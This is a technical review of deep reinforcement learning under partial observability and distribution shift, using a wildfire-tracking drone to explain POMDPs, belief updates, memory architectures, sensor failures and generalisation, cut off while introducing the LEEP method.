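# Deep reinforcement learning for uncertain, changing environments: where agents fail and what evidence deployment needs

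## How reinforcement learning agents are trained, and what reliability would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, or agent, acts on its environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent chooses actions using a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. The approach appeals to engineers when scoring an outcome is easier than specifying the right action for every situation.

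One example of a reinforcement learning agent is a small fixed-wing drone that must follow the edge of a wildfire through smoke, so that fire crews know where the front is. Apart from the smoke, most details of this example come from the simulation in Julian and Kochenderfer's *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance with Autonomous Aircraft using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next: which patches of ground are burning, how much fuel each has left, the wind, and the drone's position, heading and bank angle. The *observation* is what the drone's sensors report of the state, perhaps an image of the nearest few hundred metres with smoke hiding the middle. The *action* is the drone's choice, made ten times a second, to raise or lower its bank angle by five degrees.

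The drone receives a *reward* after each action. It might earn a point for every patch of ground it newly finds burning and lose points for flying directly over the flames, a penalty that Julian and Kochenderfer used in *Image-based Guidance of Autonomous Aircraft for Wildfire Surveillance and Prediction* (2018). People choose these numbers, which are the only description of the mission that training uses. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one mission, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *policy* is the rule, here the neural network, that turns what the drone has observed into an action.

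The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, so that nothing earlier adds information. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

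J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E denotes the average over everything random, such as gusts and sparks. Even a discount factor γ close to 1 can greatly reduce the weight of distant rewards. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its full value, and a reward a minute away for about a quarter of one per cent. If the drone turns into a valley it cannot climb out of and hits the far wall a minute later, the crash barely lowers the return at the moment of the turn.

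### Three ways to change the weights

Value-based methods learn to predict returns and then act on the predictions. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), outputs a value Q(s, a) for each possible action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and the best actions afterwards. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which Q(s, a) equals the expected value of r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the network rates a left bank at 10, the drone banks left and earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state is rated 12. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between 12.88 and 10. The agent occasionally takes a random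 action in case a low rating is wrong. Because consecutive moments of a flight are nearly alike, DQN stores past steps in a replay memory and learns from random samples of them. Each update also changes the target, so the 2015 version of DQN, summarised in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), computes targets with an older copy of the network that is refreshed only at intervals.

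Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After a batch of flights, training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The advantage, A, measures this difference as roughly the return that followed an action minus a learned prediction of the return from that state. Large changes are dangerous because the batch was collected under the old policy and becomes a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the change. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and "clip" holds that ratio within the stated bounds. With ε at 0.2, raising a good action's probability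 by more than 20%, or lowering a bad one's by more than 20%, does not increase the objective further. This limit lets PPO make several passes over each batch before discarding it and collecting more data. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39.

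Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, alongside a network that rates its actions, the critic. PPO is a close relative because it also learns to predict returns. In soft actor-critic (SAC), described by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), the critic learns much as DQN does, from stored experience and a Bellman target. SAC then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's rating of its actions. The critic is a smooth function, so calculus gives the direction of each adjustment, and the drone could choose any bank angle instead of one of two steps. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. It maximises the expected sum of r + αH, where H is the entropy, or spread, of the action probabilities and α is a weight that the algorithm tunes during training. Errors in a critic tend to make some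 actions look too good, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their ratings.

### Adding the sensors to the model

An MDP policy takes the state as input, but the drone cannot observe the state directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by adding to the MDP a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s), which gives the probability of each observation o in each state s. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) use the POMDP as their general model of a robot in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, and note that it reduces to an MDP when the sensors report the whole state without noise.

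In smoke, a fire front that has jumped the road and one that has stopped at it can produce the same grey image, but the correct turn differs between them. Tao, Guo and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) that the latest observation and action are then not enough to predict the next observation and reward, so a good policy has to use the history of both. Because a complete history grows without limit, a network can instead carry a memory state, a fixed-length summary that it updates at every step from the new observation, the action and the previous summary. This memory state stands in for the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states. Cruder substitutes are common. For example, Mnih and colleagues gave DQN the four most recent frames of each game because a single screen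 does not fully show the situation.

### Training in simulation

Trial and error takes a great deal of experience. Even relatively simple tasks can take millions of steps, according to Haarnoja and colleagues. At ten decisions a second, one million steps would keep the drone in the air for 28 hours, at first steering almost at random. The same researchers taught a small four-legged robot to walk without any simulation in about two hours, over some 400 attempts and 160,000 steps. But the robot was on flat ground, a motion-capture system measured its speed for the reward, and someone had to set it back up when it fell. They noted that too many falls would eventually damage it. A drone above a fire would not have 400 attempts to learn from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2025), Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues attribute the basic difficulty of using reinforcement learning on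 robots to the complexity and cost of dealing with the physical world. Simulated crashes damage no hardware, and modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

The drawback of training in simulation is the simulation gap, the difference between the simulator and the real environment, which roboticists also call the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues divide it into errors in how the simulated world moves and errors in simulated sensor readings, with further contributions from motors and system design. Some of their examples apply to the drone. Battery voltage drops under load, so a hard manoeuvre produces less force than the simulator predicts. Turbulence is chaotic, and simplified models cannot fully capture it. Simulators often add independent random noise to sensor readings, whereas real errors persist and cluster. The 2018 wildfire simulations had similar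 gaps. Wind pushed the fire but not the aircraft, and the simulated camera error affected a random 10% of image points, whereas a real plume can hide one whole side of the fire. Training can make the problem worse, since a policy may earn high returns by exploiting a simulator's mistakes.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the simulation gap from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The distinction is useful because the performance gap can be small even when the simulation gap is not zero. A drone that leaves a wide margin around the flames may fly well in winds that its simulator modeled inaccurately.

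When training ends, engineers usually fix the agent's weights and deploy it as a frozen policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a frozen policy gets worse until someone retrains it, because seasons, wear and the agent's own actions keep changing the world. They think an agent that still receives a trustworthy reward signal after deployment should keep learning from it. They cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching system updates itself from the outcomes of its matches, and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, which takes about two hours to go from deploying a model to collecting data for the next update.

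The wildfire drone fits their condition poorly. In simulation, the reward can use the true map of the fire, but in the field nobody has that map, and the drone would learn about crashes mainly by crashing. Test results also apply only to the weights that were tested, and each update produces an untested policy. Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that frozen policies degrade too. That is a good reason to monitor and retrain frozen policies, but it provides no evidence about the updated policy. Their recommendations include continual validation and a fallback policy, and Lyft ran extensive experiments that alternated between policies in live use before its full rollout.

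### Reliability and the average

DQN, PPO and SAC all maximise an average, which is different from reliability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards institute, adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". For a learned controller, this means a low probability of failure across stated operating conditions. Someone has to specify what counts as a failure (such as losing the aircraft, or misplacing the fire front by more than 200 metres for five minutes), the unit of exposure (such as a mission or a flight hour), and the range of wind, smoke and terrain that the claim covers.

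A high average return guarantees none of this. Suppose policy A scores 100 on 99 missions and crashes on the hundredth, scoring 0, while policy B scores 95 every time. A averages 99 and B averages 95, so training favors A, which destroys one drone in every hundred flights. A larger penalty for crashing can reverse this, but a crash has to score below −400 before B has the higher average. Even then, higher scores on the other missions can offset the penalty. If A finds a way to score 105 on those missions, its average with a crash at −400 is 99.95, and training favors it again even though it crashes just as often. Details of the algorithm can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. To steady training across different games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and acknowledged that the agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from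 small ones. Under that scheme, a crash would receive the same penalty as a trivial error.

Test averages are also poor at revealing rare failures. Julian and Kochenderfer judged their controllers by mean reward over 20 simulated fires, which is a sensible way to compare how well two controllers track a fire front. But Policy A would have an 82% chance of completing 20 missions without a crash. Behdin and colleagues raise a more basic objection for agents that run indefinitely. A long-run average is a sound measure only if the agent's starting point makes no difference in the end, and irreversible failures break that condition.

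A failure probability can mislead if it combines all conditions. If nine in ten missions are in light smoke, a drone that fails once in 1,000 missions in light smoke and once in ten in heavy smoke has an overall failure rate of about 1.1%. That rate is much too high for light smoke and much too low for heavy smoke, when crews need the drone most. This is why reliability is defined for stated conditions. NIST uses a separate word, robustness, for the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody anticipated.

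A drone that earns a high return in simulation may still fail often over a real fire, for two reasons. The first is partial observability, which means that the current observation does not determine the state. The drone has to act without seeing the whole fire front. The second is distribution shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a change in at least one part of the process that generates an agent's experience. For example, a drone that trained on slow grass fires may meet a fast one in dry timber.

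## Acting when the agent cannot see everything

Suppose that smoke hides a road, and the wildfire drone must tell a fire crew whether the fire has crossed it. The drone cannot be certain, but it can keep track of how likely each answer is. A belief state does this by giving every possible state s a probability b(s). After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

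b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over every state s that the environment might have been in and gives a prediction of how the environment has changed since the last observation. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that best explain the new sensor reading. O depends on the action here because a low pass over the road gives a clearer picture than a high one. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that a correct belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state. An agent that maintains one can discard its old observations.

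The same paper contains the Tiger problem, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them and can listen before opening either. The drone example uses the same numbers. The fire has either crossed the road or stopped at it, with equal probability at the start. Each look has a reward of −1 and is right 85% of the time. A correct report to the crew has a reward of 10, and a wrong one has a reward of −100. Reporting without looking therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45.

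If one look shows fire beyond the road, the probability that it has crossed rises to 85%, but the expected reward for reporting is still negative, at 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second look also shows fire there, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and the expected reward for reporting is about +6.7 before subtracting the penalty for looking. If the second look shows no fire there, the probability returns to 50%. When only one decision remains, reporting has a higher expected reward than looking again only if the drone is more than 90% sure that the fire has crossed.

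In the original problem, a new tiger appears as soon as the agent opens a door, and later rewards count for less. The best rule in that case is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. For a single fire without discounting, a lead of three is better because it earns about 5.2 on average after subtracting the penalties for looking, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. Less accurate sensors require a larger lead. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the best rule required a lead of five, so the agent also had to remember more.

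The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, but a fire may move between observations. Suppose a fire that has stopped at the road has a 10% chance of crossing it between observations. A drone that was 97% sure the fire had stopped is then only 87% sure by the next step, and reporting "stopped" is worth about −4 again. The transition function T in the update accounts for older observations becoming less reliable.

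Looking does not affect the fire and is useful only because it improves the report that follows. A policy that always acted on the most likely state would report after the first look and lose 6.5 on average. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the POMDP model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. For the drone, gathering information might mean climbing above the smoke or circling to the upwind side, which would leave the rest of the front unwatched, so the agent has to learn when the better view is worth it.

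### What exact planning costs

In principle, a planner could work out the best action for every belief state in advance. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that doing so for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with problem size. Such problems are even less likely than NP-complete ones to have efficient algorithms. When the agent sees the full state, the same task takes only polynomial time.

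*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) shows that when the number of steps has no fixed limit, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a given level of return. This is true with or without discounting.

Both theorems concern the worst case, and many particular problems are easier. For example, a drone could follow the best rule for the Tiger problem with a simple counter. Without discounting, even approximating the best return is undecidable in general. Discounting makes approximation possible because a long enough finite plan comes arbitrarily close to the best infinite one. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99, everything after step 1,000 changes the return by at most 0.0043. Limiting the search to small policies also helps somewhat, though *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places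 even that task in NP^PP, a class with no known efficient algorithm. Planners that track a sample of possible states, instead of all of them, can handle much larger problems than exact methods.

Kaelbling and colleagues reported in 1998 that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. A map of 100 by 100 patches of ground, each burning or not, has 2^10,000 possible states. The belief update also requires the functions T and O, which nobody knows exactly for a real fire seen through smoke.

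### Learning what to remember

The simplest alternative is to ignore the past and choose each action from the latest observation. Such a policy must act the same way in every place that looks the same, so it can get stuck in a loop. Kaelbling and colleagues note that choosing actions somewhat randomly helps, but that effective behaviour requires memory.

Applied researchers often treat partially observable problems as fully observable. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, where a defender rarely sees everything an intruder has done. Twenty of the papers clearly made this error, and another 20 did so to a lesser degree. Eight of those 40 acknowledged the mismatch but left it unsolved. The reviewed papers were well cited or came from leading venues, but they all belonged to one field, so the proportions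 may not apply to robotics.

Memory is not always the right remedy. McFadden and colleagues re-examined an agent that searches websites for security holes. The agent's designers had merged several kinds of web-page element into one input. Separating them enlarged the observation from 47 numbers to 53, and the share of holes the agent found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% across 20 training runs. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (59.4% to 90.9% and 76.7% to 94.0%), so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, it makes sense to check whether the missing information is available before training a network to infer it.

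When the information is not available, deep agents learn a memory state. They don't need T or O, because training adjusts how the network updates its memory along with the rest of the policy. But training rewards the network only for remembering what raised the return in simulation, so the memory state is not guaranteed to match the true belief state and may omit something that matters only in deployment. There are four common designs for this memory.

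- Frame stacking feeds the last few observations to the network together. It is enough to reveal speed and direction, but at ten decisions a second, four frames cover less than half a second.
- Recurrent networks carry a list of numbers from step to step. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new memory is (1 − u) × old memory + u × candidate memory, where the network computes u, between 0 and 1, from the current input and its memory. A u near 0 preserves the past and a u near 1 overwrites it. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks use separate gates for forgetting, writing and output.
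- Transformers keep a window of past inputs and compute how much weight to give each one. They can retrieve a particular old observation directly, but anything that leaves the window is lost unless the design stores a summary of it. The Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), a version adapted to reinforcement learning, stores earlier internal results for this purpose.
- Structured memories impose a rule on storage. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps traces that fade exponentially, and Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken.

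### Replacing information that is out of date

A drone that saw the fire stop at the road an hour ago must update its memory when it sees flames on the other side. Most memory tests measure only whether an agent can retain a fact. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can replace an outdated fact with a new one. They compared an LSTM, GTrXL, FFM, SHM and a network without memory, all trained with PPO, and averaged the results over ten training runs with 100 test episodes each.

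In the Endless T-Maze, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor, walks to a junction and must turn left or right as the cue indicated. It then enters another corridor, where a new cue replaces the old one. The reward is 1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong turn and −0.01 for dawdling in the corridor. An episode counts as a success only if the agent gets through every corridor. The corridors either all had the same length or varied randomly in length up to a maximum. The success rates for a maximum length of five steps were as follows.

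| Corridor lengths | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Fixed | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Random | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Random | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

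The study had twelve settings, including the longer corridors, in which the agent had to replace old cues. The LSTM succeeded every time in nine of them, and its lowest score was 0.69. FFM did well when the corridors had a fixed length and almost always failed when the length varied, which suggests that it had learned a fixed timing. GTrXL scored above 0.19 in only one of the twelve settings.

Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its learned forgetting. To test this, they trained a recurrent network without gates, which succeeded in only a few settings, and a GRU, which did better. The LSTM was better than both at handling corridor lengths not used in training.

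The evidence against transformers is weaker than it appears in the table. GTrXL scored about 0.50 with a single corridor, where it had nothing to replace and guessing would have done as well, so its failure in the longer mazes cannot be attributed to difficulty with overwriting. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it trains poorly when rewards are rare, and it did succeed every time on an easy task with frequent rewards. The reported uncertainty also calls for caution. The LSTM's 0.69 came with a standard error of 0.31, but ten success rates between 0 and 1 with that average cannot produce a standard error above about 0.15. Either the 0.31 came from fewer runs or it is not a standard error.

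The second test, Color-Cubes, is like keeping a map up to date. The agent moves around a grid and must reach a cube of a given colour, but it sees the cubes' colours only at certain moments. The easiest version has one cube and requires no updating. GTrXL, FFM and SHM all scored 1.00 on it, the LSTM scored 0.52 and the network without memory scored 0. The medium and extreme versions have three cubes on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent must reach three targets in succession, and cubes other than the target sometimes jump to new positions. In the medium version, the agent sees the new positions and colours after a jump. In the extreme version, it sees only the positions and has to infer which cube moved.

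Every architecture scored zero on both. Shchendrigin and colleagues interpret this as a failure to keep several facts current at once, since simply forgetting old facts does not help. That is plausible, but the five agents did not include one that could see the colours throughout for comparison, so the zeros could also mean that PPO failed to learn the task for another reason, such as poor exploration.

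### Whether a benchmark measures memory at all

Tao and colleagues built their benchmark, POBAX, around this missing comparison. They call a task *memory-improvable* if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, when everything else is as equal as possible. A good memory should close the gap between the two. In the game Battleship, for example, the poorest observation shows only whether the last shot hit. A richer one shows every previous hit and miss, which is what an agent with perfect memory would know. Showing the ships themselves would set an unfair target, because memory can't reveal a ship that nobody has fired at.

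Several popular tests lack this gap. One common method hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated walking robot. Tao and colleagues trained agents on such tasks with 30 seeds each. On most of them, recurrent networks with partial information outperformed memoryless networks that received the full state. The memoryless networks already had the hidden information, so the recurrent networks must have helped in some way other than recovering it. Many of the position-only tasks also require memory of only a few past steps, enough to estimate velocity. When a test only adds random noise to the readings, agents without memory may already do well.

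Gains from other training choices can be mistaken for better memory. In a maze task, Tao and colleagues raised the number of parallel simulations from 64 to 256 while keeping the total experience the same, and performance generally improved. Wider networks also helped. A new memory design tested with more parallel simulations than the designs it is compared with could therefore perform better even if its memory is no better.

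POBAX includes only tasks on which an agent with more information outscores one with poor observations, among them mazes, Battleship and robots controlled from camera images. On every task, three agents with memory (a recurrent PPO agent, a variant designed for partial observability and a transformer) scored higher than the agent with poor observations but lower than the one with more information. Tao and colleagues left out one maze because it combined localisation with difficult exploration and rare rewards. They recommend the ordinary T-maze only as a basic check that a memory works, which is a reason for caution in generalising from the Endless T-Maze results.

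### When sensors drop out

For a deployed agent, partial observability often comes from broken or blocked sensors. *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on memory for robots, notes that most earlier work either assumed that sensor readings were noisy but never interrupted, or tested synthetic noise without lasting outages. In *When Sensors Fail* (2026), Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues tested PPO with such outages on four simulated robots. In their model, each sensor can fail alone or with its whole group, as when several sensors share a power line.

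They also proved a bound on the damage. If p is the fraction of time that a sensor works and h is the average size of its reading, then

expected loss ≤ (L_Q × L_π / (1 − γ)) × Σ (1 − p)h

where the sum runs over the sensors. L_π measures how sharply the policy's actions change when its readings change, and L_Q measures how sharply the expected return changes with the action. The bound therefore favours policies that respond smoothly to their inputs. It grows in proportion to the time that sensors are down, and it is the same whether they fail together or separately.

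A second part of the theorem limits the loss with high probability instead of on average. This bound adds a term that grows with the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the current condition of the robot and its sensors stops mattering. With γ at 0.99 and 95% confidence, the term reaches its maximum once the mixing time passes about nine steps, which is less than a second for a drone making ten decisions a second. For longer mixing times, the guarantee is no better than assuming the worst possible loss at every step.

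Two assumptions further limit the theorem's use for a wildfire drone. It assumes that failures are independent of the state, but smoke blinds a camera where the fire is. It also assumes a policy that acts only on current readings, so it does not show how much memory helps.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained a memoryless network and six designs with memory, using eight seeds for each. They set failed sensor readings to zero and told the agent which ones were missing through a separate signal. When all sensors worked, the memoryless network was often the best. When sensors failed, a plain transformer had the highest median return on all four robots, while the memoryless network had the largest average drop. Recurrent networks, state-space models (a related design with a simpler, mostly linear update) and GTrXL were all fragile. The researchers argue that a plain transformer can skip the gaps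 and use the past readings that are present, whereas a recurrent network has to pass every gap through its memory.

This seems to contradict the T-maze results, but the two tasks require different things. The T-maze agent has to hold one fact and replace it on cue, while the robots have to fill in missing readings from very recent ones. At each step, a working sensor group had a 55% chance of failing and a failed one had a 90% chance of recovering, so sensors worked about 61% of the time and the average outage lasted only 1.1 steps. A drone in thick smoke could lose its camera for hundreds of steps, and the experiments do not show which design would cope best with such a long outage. GTrXL did poorly in both studies, so "transformer" is too broad a category for choosing a memory. Engineers would do better to test candidates on outages as long as the ones they expect.

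A sensor that keeps reporting wrong values poses a different problem, because nothing indicates that its readings are unusable. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) simulated a joint sensor whose readings had shifted, as might happen after a hard impact. None of the recurrent policies could move the robot with learning switched off, but two recovered close to their original performance after further training. Memory can make up for missing information if training included similar gaps, but here the policies had to learn something new. Limited training data can also create partial observability by leaving the agent unsure which kind of environment it is in.

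### Training with information the agent will not have

Engineers can speed up training by using the full state, which is available in the simulator. In teacher-student training, they first train a teacher policy that receives the true state, such as the complete fire map. The teacher learns quickly because it needs no memory. They then train a student, the only policy that will be used in the field, to choose the same actions from sensor readings alone. The teacher's actions give the student a target at every step, instead of a reward that may arrive much later. Often the student controls the simulated drone while the teacher supplies the action it would have taken at each moment, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

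The method works well when normal operation reveals what the student needs to know. For instance, a walking robot learns about the ground from every step it takes. Legged robots trained this way can also learn to discount bad sensor data.

Imitating a teacher fails when the student can get the information it needs only through an action that the teacher never needs. In the road example, the teacher can see the fire, so it reports correctly at once without looking and scores 10. In identical smoke, half of its examples are labelled "crossed" and half "stopped". The student that imitates these examples best gives each report a 50% chance, never looks, and averages −45. A larger memory or more examples would not help, because none of the examples includes a look. A drone that waited for a lead of two would average +4.

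Some planning methods also undervalue gathering information. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) examines planners that simplify a POMDP by choosing actions as if uncertainty about the state would resolve itself. In its version of the Tiger problem, opening the right door gives a reward of 100, and listening reveals the tiger's position but gives a reward of −1. These planners assign a value of 100 to opening a door immediately, although its expected value is 50. They therefore skip listening first, which is worth 99.

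One remedy is to continue training the student by reinforcement learning on the mission's reward, with enough random exploration that it sometimes tries looking. Another is to give the true state only to the critic in an actor-critic method. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use the fire map while the actor learns from sensor readings alone. The actor then maximises the return it can achieve with those readings, and looking increases that return because it prevents wrong reports. The critic also needs the drone's history, because the expected return depends on what the drone has already seen. With the same fire across the same road, a drone that has looked twice will probably report correctly, while one that has just arrived can only guess.

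## Why good training performance does not carry over to new situations

In the road example, smoke hid the fire from the drone's camera, but an agent with perfect sensors can also fail if it has not learned what its readings mean. Suppose the wildfire drone trains on 200 simulated fires, each with its own terrain, fuel and starting point, and then flies over a new fire from the same simulator. The range of possible fires has not changed, but the return may still drop because some of what the network learned works only on the 200 training fires.

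Researchers model this with a *contextual MDP*, in which the context (here the terrain, fuel and starting point) stays the same throughout an episode but differs between episodes. The agent trains on a limited set of contexts and then faces others from the same source. The *generalisation gap* is its average return on the training contexts minus its average return on unseen ones.

Other kinds of machine learning have a similar gap. An image classifier, for example, usually makes more mistakes on new photographs than on those it trained on. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that reinforcement learning has an additional problem, because the strategy that earns the most reward in the training contexts can be the wrong one for new contexts.

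### Uncertainty that remains after training

One example is a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot's neural network can learn to read all of their maps perfectly. Training then favours the map, because reading it works 100% of the time in those zoos. If the network reads only 80% of new maps correctly, the robot finds the otters in 80% of new zoos, when peeking would have found them in 95%. More training in the same zoos does not help, because reading the map is still the best strategy there.

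The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is an MDP, not a POMDP. But many ways of reading maps work in all the training zoos, and the robot does not know which will work in the next one. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as a hidden part of the state and call the result the *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

Let D be the evidence from the training contexts, and let P(M) be the prior probability that M is the true environment. Bayes' rule then gives P(M | D), the probability of M given that evidence. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of M from P(M | D), and the agent acts in that environment until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), where s is the current state within M, but the agent observes only s. The transition function is that of M, so s changes during the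 episode while M stays fixed.

Proposition 5.1 of the paper relates this model to performance in new situations:

J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The left side is the expected return of policy π in the epistemic POMDP. The right side is its expected return at test time, given the evidence from training. The two sides are equal because they average the same returns over the same distribution, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best policy for new situations, on average. Even an agent with perfect sensors may therefore need memory and need to gather information, as the drone did when smoke hid the road.

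The equation holds only if the prior is right, and nobody has a correct prior over wildfires. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that even an approximate P(M | D) is hard to maintain when the observations are images. The proposition defines what a good policy would maximise, but not how to find one.

A policy that is optimal in nearly every possible environment can still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and −200 in the other 1%, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of environments, but its average reward is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step. Choosing at random between acting and doing nothing does better, averaging about −0.5.

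Another shortcut, choosing only among the actions that are best in each possible environment, can miss the best action under uncertainty. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Action A earns 1 in one and −2 in the other, action B does the reverse, and action C earns 0 in both. A and B both average −0.5, so an agent without memory should choose C, even though C is not the best action in either environment. Similarly, a drone that cannot tell which flank of a fire will spread might do best to wait where it can see both, although that would be second best in either case.

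Some of the performance drop in new environments may also be unavoidable. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that for certain families of contextual MDPs, no method can find the optimal policy for each unseen environment in advance.

### Making the same wrong guess twenty times

Ghosh and colleagues tested their argument on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with ten possible labels. The agent guesses the label of each picture. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. To rule out poor exploration as a cause of failure, they filled its replay memory at the start with every possible guess for every training picture.

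The trained DQN agent always gave the same answer to the same picture. This is optimal in training, where its first guess is right. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same mistake until time ran out. Two other agents did equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed randomly after a first mistake, and the other tried labels from most to least likely, ruling out each wrong one.

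The differences can be large even when the first guess is usually right. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of new pictures.

- Repeating the first guess costs 20 in the 10% of episodes where it is wrong, or 2.0 on average.
- Guessing at random among all ten labels after a first mistake costs about 0.9 on average.
- Eliminating labels in random order after the first guess costs 0.5 on average. When the first guess is wrong, the right label is equally likely to be anywhere among the remaining nine, so the agent makes four more mistakes on average, for a total of five.

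All three agents have the same classifier, whose first guess is right 90% of the time. The agent that eliminates labels does better because it remembers which ones it has tried. Random choice is a poor substitute for this memory. With no time limit, the best policy without memory chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. If the nine other labels are equally likely, that policy makes 2.6 wrong guesses on average, about five times as many as elimination.

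Elimination also depends on feedback, since the agent knows a guess was wrong when the episode continues. A drone that has mistaken sunlit rock for a fire front might get a similar clue because the "front" never moves. If its policy does not use this clue, the drone could circle the rock until its battery runs down.

### Training several policies and linking them

An agent should be more cautious or exploratory where its training leaves the best action uncertain. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere, as SAC's entropy bonus tends to do, can make the agent less decisive even where the best action is clear. Ghosh and colleagues propose Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), which uses disagreement between policies as a rough measure of uncertainty.

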